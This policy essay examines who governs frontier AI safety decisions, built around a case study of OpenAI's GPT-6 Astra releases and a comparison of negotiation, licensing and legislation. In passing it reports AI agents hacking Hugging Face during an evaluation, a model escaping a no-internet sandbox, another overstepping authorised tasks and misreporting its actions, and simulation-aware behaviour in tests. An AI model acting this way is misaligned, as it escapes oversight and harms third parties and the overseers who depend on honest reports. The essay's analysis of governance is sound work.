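# Who Decides on AI Safety: Agreements Between Governments, AI Developers and Cloud Providers Outside Legislative Oversight

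## Which decisions are at stake and how legislatures normally control them

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, called frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers used to train and run them. Governments care about these models because one that can write software can also find ways into a hospital's network, and one that works for hours with little supervision may do things nobody asked it to do. AI safety is the effort to make such harms unlikely. Much of that effort is engineering, but some of it is deciding how much risk the public should bear.

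For medicines or aircraft, a legislature passes a law, an agency applies it, and a company needs the agency's approval before it can sell the product. Companies that develop frontier models mostly decide for themselves, under documents they have written and understandings with ministries and agencies that no legislature has voted on. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and describes the developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. The paper's ratings are one analyst's judgment, but that description fits the United States fairly well, and most of the leading developers are based there.

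### Three forms of delegation

Delegation means leaving a decision of public importance to a private party. A government can do it by agreement, by reference or by default.

In delegation by agreement, a public body and a company decide between themselves what each will do. For example, OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examine its model GPT-6 Astra before release. No British statute required OpenAI to do this, and the decision to release the model remained OpenAI's.

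In delegation by reference, a law refers to rules that the company writes. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but leaves most of the content to them. OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

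Delegation by default needs no document, because when no law covers a decision, whoever owns the model makes it. A legislature can choose this on purpose. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, defended it in September 2026, saying "They can self-police, they can self-regulate" (quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). A legislature can also drift into it. The same article reported that neither party was united behind a plan and that no safety bill had enough support to pass.

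### The decisions

Six kinds of decision come up again and again:

- What counts as a dangerous capability. A developer's safety framework names the abilities it watches for and the level at which it will act.
- Whether a model is safe enough to release, given the safeguards around it.
- Who gets access early, or gets a version with fewer restrictions.
- Which uses the model refuses, for everyone or for users the developer distrusts.
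- When to pause or stop training, and when to start again.
- What to report about tests and accidents, to whom, and how soon.

A developer's definition of danger shapes many of its other decisions, because it looks hardest for the capabilities it has chosen to track. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the acceleration of AI research. A tracked capability must threaten "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

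The framework also tracked persuasion until OpenAI removed it in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the change as the company no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning, dealt with the problem better. The argument is coherent, since slow damage to public debate would probably fail a test of immediacy, but OpenAI also wrote that test. The EU code of practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI covers this risk in a separate governance framework that it wrote with the code in view.

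### GPT-6 Astra, August to October 2026

OpenAI's handling of two models, GPT-6 Astra and its planned successor GPT-6.1 Astra, involved all six kinds of decision within about three months.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the threshold at which a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity. The model must be able either to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and may decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Congress could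 have set a different threshold or chosen a different decision-maker by statute, but it had done neither.

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. In 2025 OpenAI had no such standards and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how one reads it. On a strict reading, a model that may be Critical requires a full halt until the standards exist. A lenient reading would allow some work to continue, because OpenAI only suspected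 that Astra was Critical and the new controls were the beginnings of the standards. OpenAI settled the question by acting on the lenient reading. It promised that "relevant government agencies" would test the model, but mentioned no power for them to delay it.

A broader pause overlapped with these events. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. Afterwards, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The framework doesn't specify how long a pause should last. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after meeting security requirements it had written in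 the meantime. It was also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, because models were reaching levels that were only hypothetical when it was written. Federal agencies probably had no power designed for ordering a longer pause, since a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would give the Department of Homeland Security what Roll Call calls a new power to order model shutdowns.

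On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical, the first model it had put at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it assembled a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws outside the set. In trials led by outside or in-house experts, it also built a chain of attacks that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

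The same post announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so the public learned of the finding that triggers a halt and the finding that lifts it on the same day. The evidence for the safeguards included attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% does not measure how often an attacker would succeed, because other safeguards, such as automatic monitoring, back up the model's refusals. Somebody still had to judge that the safeguards as a whole were good enough. The framework calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, but the post gives none.

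OpenAI then decided to reserve advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Ordinary users would face extra checks, which Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted might interrupt legitimate work. The phased release began on September 3, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

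OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, lists evaluations by two outside testers, UK AISI and the private organisation Apollo Research. UK AISI's results fit poorly with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model, meaning the one that best keeps to what people intend. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that, in UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test, which offered models a chance to cheat by attacking surrounding systems, had the opposite result, in which Astra never tried and Sol had a rate of 56% (OpenAI gave 48% two days later, on what appears to be the same test). The results show that a public tester and the developer could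 form different impressions of the same model, and that only the developer's impression decided the launch. They don't prove that the release was a mistake, because the UK runs left out OpenAI's standard safeguards and Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation.

Two public bodies had some power over what happened next. California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its published framework, but not simply because the attorney general would have judged the risk differently. The European Commission has more power under the EU's AI Act. It can request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. OpenAI did not mention any such request in its announcements.

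OpenAI had another incident on September 20, within three weeks of the launch, when an internal research model that it was training without internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run roughly two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If the September alert was of that kind, the company exceeded its limit by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

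OpenAI made a separate decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the September incident. It had planned to launch Astra in October, but on September 28 it said it had shelved the model, which in tests had gone beyond its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The bar was OpenAI's own standard for staying within scope and reporting honestly to users. Jain did not mention any of the three tracked capabilities when explaining the decision.

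The best evidence in the episode for trusting developers is that OpenAI held back a product it wanted to sell when no federal statute required it to. A less careful company with the same test results could have gone ahead without breaking a federal rule on release.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1 and said so on October 23, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, had described weaknesses that they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra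 AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The next day, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That is looser than the 2025 framework, which has the group review every release the framework covers. The reason may be that the newer text also covers the stages of training.

### What a legislature can normally do

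Legislative oversight is how a legislature sets, monitors and corrects what the executive does. Most oversight tools were developed for ministries and agencies, and they are much less effective when a company makes the decision.

A statute is the most far-reaching control, because it binds companies as well as officials and courts enforce it. It could define a dangerous capability, require a licence before release, or let an agency stop a training run. But passing one is slow. In the United States, both chambers must pass the same text and the president must accept it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. President Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies in September 2026, so a strict safety bill might well have needed enough votes to override a veto.

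Congress can act faster through the budget. It decides what federal agencies may spend and can forbid spending on a specific purpose. It can enlarge or close the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with developers, and it can refuse to pay for a model that a department wants to buy. But OpenAI does not need an appropriation for training, so this control did not apply to the training run that restarted on August 28.

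Legislatures often let agencies write detailed rules but limit how they do so. In the United States, an agency must usually publish a draft and take comments, courts can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute, and the Congressional Review Act gives Congress a quick procedure for cancelling a new rule, subject to the president's veto. British ministers must lay many regulations before Parliament, which can reject them. An agency that signs an agreement with one company usually makes no rule, and American law exempts contracts from the comment procedure. A company that rewrites its own safety framework is even further outside these controls, because it is not using power delegated by a legislature.

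Reporting duties impose little burden and are rather underrated. A statute can require an agency or a company to report at fixed dates or after an accident, so that legislators do not depend on voluntary disclosure. For instance, it could have required OpenAI to give notice before it resumed training, instead of the public waiting three weeks to find out.

Congressional committees can also subpoena testimony and documents from private companies as well as from officials. The Supreme Court upheld the power to compel a private witness in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). But a committee cannot order a company to change a decision. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can change anyone's legal duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A committee could have made OpenAI's chief executive explain in public why a refusal rate of 91.5% was enough, but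 it could not have stopped the launch.

Audit is the last of these controls and often comes late. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the National Audit Office, which reports to the British Parliament, check how public bodies spent their money and whether programmes did what the law intended. Their audits uncover information that nobody volunteered. Auditors could examine how well CAISI tests models, but they have no general right to inspect OpenAI's advisory group.

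Rost borrows an account of accountability from political theory that helps sort these controls. Someone outside must be able to see what the decision-maker did (information), demand reasons for it (debate) and impose consequences (judgment). Legislatures get information from reports and audits, demand reasons in hearings, and impose consequences through statutes and budgets. In the Astra case, OpenAI volunteered a good deal of information, but only its own board had a general power to reverse its decisions.

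Without a new statute, governments and companies deal with each other through a handful of other instruments, which differ greatly in what they require.

| Instrument | Who signs | Legal force | Who can enforce it | Does a legislature vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge (voluntary commitment) | The company, sometimes alongside a government | Normally none as a promise, though a misleading public statement can break consumer-protection law | Nobody directly; a consumer-protection agency if the pledge deceived customers | No |
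| Memorandum of understanding | A company and a ministry or agency | Normally none; it states what the parties intend | Normally nobody; either side can walk away | No |
| Testing agreement | A developer and a government testing body, such as CAISI or UK AISI | Depends on its terms; a duty of confidentiality may bind even where access is voluntary | The two parties, for the terms that bind | No |
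| Executive order | The US president | Binds federal agencies; reaches companies only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives | The president, through the agencies; courts can block an unlawful order | No, though Congress can usually override it by statute |
| Purchase contract | A government agency and a supplier | Binds both | The two parties, through contract remedies and the courts | Not on the contract, only on the money |
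| Cloud contract | A cloud provider and its customer, which may be a developer or an agency | Binds both | The two parties, in court or arbitration | No, except on the money when an agency is the customer |
| Code of practice (EU) | Developers that choose to sign | Voluntary, but following it helps a developer to show that it meets binding duties in the AI Act | The European Commission, which enforces the duties in the Act | On the Act, not on the code |

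## Three views of who should decide

OpenAI alone decided that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release and that GPT-6.1 Astra was not. There are three main views of who should make such decisions. On the negotiation view, governments should first reach agreements with developers and legislate only once they have seen what works. On the licensing view, the state should set safety goals and license private overseers to check that developers meet them. On the legislation view, legislatures should write the rules, and ministries and companies should work within them.

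### Negotiate first

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of negotiation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts Joe Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with working "hand-in-hand with American industry" and stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licence or permit for AI models.

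On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). In it, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal reproduced in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

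Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's reasons that day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported his preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, and two wire reports, IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* and IANS's *Vance warns AI firms against liability shield*, quote him at length. His remarks and Trump's add up to an argument with four premises:

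1. Developers understand their models better than officials do. "Most bureaucrats just know way less about this", Vance said, than the people who build the products.
2. A government and a company can settle an agreement, and change it, faster than a legislature can pass a law.
3. Nobody yet knows which rules would help. Vance wants to "try what has worked in the past" and add to it if it fails, because a "massive new regulatory regime" could make the problem worse.
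4. The United States is in a race with China. In May, as Fortune (2026) reported, Trump refused to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

The conclusion is that governments should agree on safety measures with developers now and leave legislation until experience shows a need for it.

The premise about expertise is largely true. The Tech Force, a federal programme that has been recruiting cybersecurity specialists, had hired ten people by the time Trump signed the June order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). But an agency doesn't need to know more than a company to regulate it. The Food and Drug Administration copes with the same gap in knowledge by making drug companies produce the evidence and then judging it, though Vance has doubts about copying that agency for AI. UK AISI's tests of Astra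 also suggest that a public body can learn enough to find behaviour that a developer's own tests did not show.

Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, warns that regulation can cause long delays. It cites the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. Some full studies have taken more than four or five years, and Wildeford blames the process for stalling clean-energy projects that an environmental law should help. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, draws the opposite lesson from the pace of AI. He told the Associated Press that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", and that the accord is "no substitute for hard law". Both can be right, because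 rapid change is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute but doesn't justify denying an agency the power to act quickly.

Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, argues that governments should learn which safety practices work before legislating. A company first writes a policy for itself, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Practices that work become normal across the industry. If some companies still ignore them, or if they prove too weak, the legislature makes them compulsory and perhaps stricter. This gives the government evidence that a rule is workable before it imposes the rule on everyone.

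His model is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations and federal regulators later built on them. But Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when passenger airlines were only beginning, and it introduced federal licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft. Aviation supports the idea that rules improve with experience, but much of that experience came after the first statute.

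Wildeford also points out that commitments can have legal effects without new legislation. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for help with cyberattacks, a developer that skips the test may lose in court even if it never promised anything. Existing law also covers a good deal of misuse. After a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under telephone rules that predate deepfakes.

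Vance also named product liability, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice as existing legal safeguards, and said it would be a "huge mistake" to give AI companies the kind of immunity that Section 230 gives websites for what their users post. So his position is stricter than "self-policing" suggests. Its weakness is that companies become liable only after the harm has happened. A fine or a damages award may deter carelessness with ordinary products, but the harms that OpenAI's framework counts as severe could cost more than a developer can pay.

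Vance and Wildeford disagree about competition. Vance treats it as a safeguard, presumably because customers can leave a company whose products hurt them. Wildeford sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if everyone does it. Customers can punish a product that fails them much more easily than one that works well for them but puts strangers at risk, and most of the dangers that safety frameworks track involve the second kind of product.

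The argument from China assumes that binding rules would slow American developers enough to matter, though its supporters rarely say so explicitly. Trump has said the race will have no "second place", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called earlier that month for leading companies to slow down. If these companies can pause by choice, a legal duty to pause for a similar time would probably not cause them to lose the race to China. A defender of the argument could reply that companies can choose when to pause, while a statute might not let them.

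Two kinds of evidence would count heavily against negotiating first. The first is companies abandoning commitments when keeping them becomes expensive. Wildeford notes that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. The second is evidence that a powerful AI system might not allow a second attempt, which also worries him. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a legislature can't respond this way to a disaster it doesn't survive. This is why he supports commitments as a beginning and expects stronger measures to become necessary soon.

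The other is a failure to turn experience into law. If commitments are a stage on the way to legislation, they should become more exact over time. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press, in a report the Los Angeles Times ran, that the 2026 accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that companies accepted under Biden. The administration has also resisted legislation by others. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration does want a light national standard,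 but its opposition to the Utah bill fits badly with a plan to learn what works and then put it into law.

Negotiation without settled rules can also hurt the companies. In June, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his "ad hoc crackdown" worse than anything Biden had proposed.

### Set the goals and license the overseers

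*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that neither governments nor companies can decide on AI safety alone. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first circulated the proposal in 2019.

According to Hadfield and Clark, governments have a "technical deficit". They control behaviour mainly through the text of statutes, regulations and judgments, which works when somebody can state in advance what a product should do and then check that it does. Suppose a bank decides on loans with a simple formula based on age, gender and credit score. A regulator can read the formula's four numbers, object to one and have it changed. A large language model contains billions of numbers that no human wrote, and customers put it to uses that its developer never tested. Passing laws faster would not solve this problem. Somebody has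 to invent ways of checking such systems, and they think the public sector is unlikely to do it.

Companies have the skill to decide but have a "democratic deficit". Deciding how much danger the public should accept in exchange for a more useful system, and whose losses count, requires value judgments, which democracies normally leave to people whom citizens can remove. For example, no experiment could establish that OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, thousands of deaths, is the right one. Many governments have handed the question to technical standards bodies, but this doesn't help much, because industry supplies much of the expertise in those bodies and voters have no control over them.

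If both deficits are real, it makes sense to divide the work. The government sets the results it wants and requires companies to buy the services of a licensed private overseer, which works out how to achieve and check those results. Hadfield and Clark add that competition between overseers would reward better methods, and that one overseer could hold licences in several countries, which might help where governments agree on little beyond abstract principles. The idea has supporters who might be expected to oppose regulation. Dean Ball, the lead drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, favours a form of private oversight under public authority. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued for years that industry should handle AI regulation alone, but in 2024 he called for a market in AI testing companies.

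The argument assumes that goals can be separated from methods, which is hard to do in AI safety. Whether Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% was good enough, for instance, depends partly on how its other safeguards perform, which is a technical matter, and partly on how much risk is tolerable. An overseer that chooses the test and the pass mark is therefore choosing part of the goal. Hadfield and Clark suggest outcomes such as the frequency of fraudulent transactions or a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, which are events common enough to measure. A government that wants fewer AI-assisted biological attacks has no comparable rate to measure, so it would have to judge overseers by the quality of their reasoning, which brings back the technical deficit. Hadfield and Clark do not expect the proposal to work in all circumstances, and it looks strongest for common harms and weakest for the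 rare catastrophes that safety frameworks are mostly about.

Evidence that public testing bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI can recruit well and keep up with developers could undermine the licensing view, because governments would then need less private help. So could evidence that overseers go easy on the companies that pay them, which would make the scheme an indirect form of self-regulation. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, raised a similar concern about the accord, warning in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that internal teams and hired evaluators are both exposed to undue pressure.

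### Let legislatures set the rules

A dispute over military AI in February 2026 produced the clearest statements of the legislation view. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of government contracts. Several commentators thought there was a larger problem than which side was right. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) objected to a defence secretary and a chief executive settling such terms between themselves at all.

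The case he and others make has three premises:

1. Some decisions about AI are decisions about public power and public risk, and only elected bodies have the authority to make them.
2. Limits that rest on an agreement last only as long as both sides want them to. Only legislation, Rozenshtein writes, creates "constraints that survive a change of AI supplier or the White House's occupant".
3. An agreement binds nobody who hasn't signed it, so a government or a customer can go round a careful company by finding a less careful one.

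Legislatures should therefore set the limits for everyone, and leave negotiation to fill in what the law leaves open.

To support the point about authority, Rozenshtein argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly. He has some sympathy for Anthropic's limits and little trust in the Trump administration, but he thinks siding with the company against this administration is too easy. As a harder case, he imagines a different president in 2029 whose AI supplier, say xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He argues that people who support corporate vetoes only when the company shares their politics aren't acting on principle. He also accepts that Anthropic is free to decline to sell, in which case the Pentagon can buy elsewhere.

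Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, gives companies more of a role. Daniel Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. He notes that aerospace and cybersecurity suppliers routinely attach operating limits to what they sell, and sees no reason to forbid AI companies from doing the same. A safeguard built into the model can back up the government's own checks. But he thinks people will treat guardrails as negotiable if contract pressure can remove them, whereas guardrails in law can become "stable expectations". Kat Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, more bluntly describes the terms for AI in warfare as the work of "some men in a room, with no democratic input and no durability".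 OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's collapsed, and as Duffy points out, if the government breaks the terms, OpenAI's remedy is to walk away.

All three were writing about how the military uses AI, where Congress already controls the money and regulates purchasing in detail. Their argument needs some adjustment to apply to decisions about releasing a model. The premise about authority carries over easily, since the public bears the risk of a release whether or not it buys the product. The premise about durability is, if anything, stronger, because amending a contract takes two parties, while a developer can change its safety framework without anyone else's consent, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. Executive orders are also easy to reverse. Trump repealed Biden's order on AI risks on the first day of his second term, and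 his administration has since cancelled the requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government.

The September accord does not cover companies that didn't sign it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House lunch, The Korea Times reported, but neither company is among the six signatories. Both are major cloud providers and have published safety frameworks. A statute could cover them, along with developers founded after the lunch. Liability law narrows this gap a little, for the reasons Wildeford gives, but only where a victim can identify the company at fault and prove its negligence.

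Supporters of legislation have a harder time showing that legislatures would do the job well. Durability protects bad laws as effectively as good ones, and Congress passed the environmental review law that Wildeford uses as an example for excellent reasons. Definitions are particularly difficult. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of "superintelligence", defined partly by a system's ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Astra can already do the second. Depending on how the bill combines its criteria, a ban that seems to concern the distant future might cover models already on sale.

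Congress may also fail to act. At the height of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Duffy found little from Congress beyond a letter from four senators urging both sides to keep talking. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump keeps his veto, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

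The legislation view would be much weaker if statutes copied what developers had already written, if they came too late to affect the models they were meant for, or if companies kept voluntary commitments under pressure as reliably as they meet legal duties. None of this would refute the view's claim about democratic authority, but a legislature with the right to decide offers little protection if it cannot decide competently.

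### Where the views meet

The three camps overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. According to the text The Western Journal published, the signatories of the September accord agreed that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They did not say when, or how they would decide that it was time. People close to the accord already interpret it differently. Basu noted that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vance himself said that regulation could make people safer if the government designed it carefully.

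Licensing would have to start with legislation, because only a law can force a developer to hire an overseer. And nobody who favors legislation proposes that Congress write the tests. Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide what the military may buy and what suppliers must or must not build into their products, which leaves many questions for experts to settle.

Individual companies also support more than one of these views. Anthropic signed the accord and has drafted a federal bill, and one of its founders is a leading advocate of licensed overseers. OpenAI signed the accord and has asked for federal law. Much of the dispute is therefore about what should happen until a law passes. Under negotiation, the developer decides during that time. People who trust developers can accept this for years, while those who don't see every month without a statute as a decision in the companies' favour.

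### What companies want from a federal law

Vance told reporters in September that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He named no company and did not explain what he thought they stood to gain. His later warning about the largest developers forming a "cartel" suggests one possibility, that big companies can afford rules that would put a small rival out of business. He gave that warning on the same day that six large companies promised the White House they would meet to set common standards.

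State legislators have nearly the opposite fear. They expect the companies to seek a weak federal law that pre-empts, or overrides, state law. If Congress passed a milder law than California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and overrode that act, developers would have fewer duties than if Congress had done nothing. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, and predicted that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court".

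They had reason to be alert. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the idea kept coming back, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. As introduced, it would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas.

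But pre-emption can come with a strong federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a draft in September that would override state AI laws, but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Companies that accepted this bargain would get one set of rules in exchange for a regulator with real power.

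Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, answered the suspicion at a panel in December. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said the industry wants one standard that a company can follow in all 50 states. As an example of conflicting rules, he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He argued that such conflicts burden small businesses most. The trade group's chief economist has estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

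The complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable for companies that sell ordinary online services, but much less persuasive for frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the failed Utah bill reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, so neither would affect many small businesses.

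Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. A company that sincerely wants a single demanding standard should be happy with that. In November, before the panel met, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, proposed revising it so that state laws that protect people better than the federal act would survive. Developers that support this version will go a long way towards answering state legislators' suspicion about their motives, but they will confirm it if they support only versions that cancel stricter state laws. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues.

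### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values and no evidence will settle it. A person who thinks that only elected bodies may decide how much risk the public bears will not change their mind because a company decided well. But much of the argument turns on five questions of fact:

- **Do commitments bind the companies that make them?** Negotiation can deliver much of what a statute would if developers keep their promises when a launch or a contract is at stake. The White House has been ambiguous about this. When Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false tip about a homicide to a police website, the White House called notification and repair "not optional", although the accord it had just signed is voluntary.
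- **Does testing give the state a say over release?** Supporters of negotiation can point to public bodies that examine models before launch. That matters less if the developer may ignore the results. Testing also bears on the licensing view, because a government that tests well has less need of private overseers.
- **Who has the last word on how governments use the models?** Rozenshtein and Duffy believe that a supplier's limits cannot hold against a determined government. If they are wrong, and contracts do restrain ministries in practice, legislation is less urgent.
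- **What can outsiders see?** Each view relies on somebody noticing when a developer falls short, whether that is the public, a licensed overseer or a committee of Congress. Wildeford says explicitly that the pressure behind voluntary commitments works only if governments and people pay attention, and they cannot pay attention to what they never learn.
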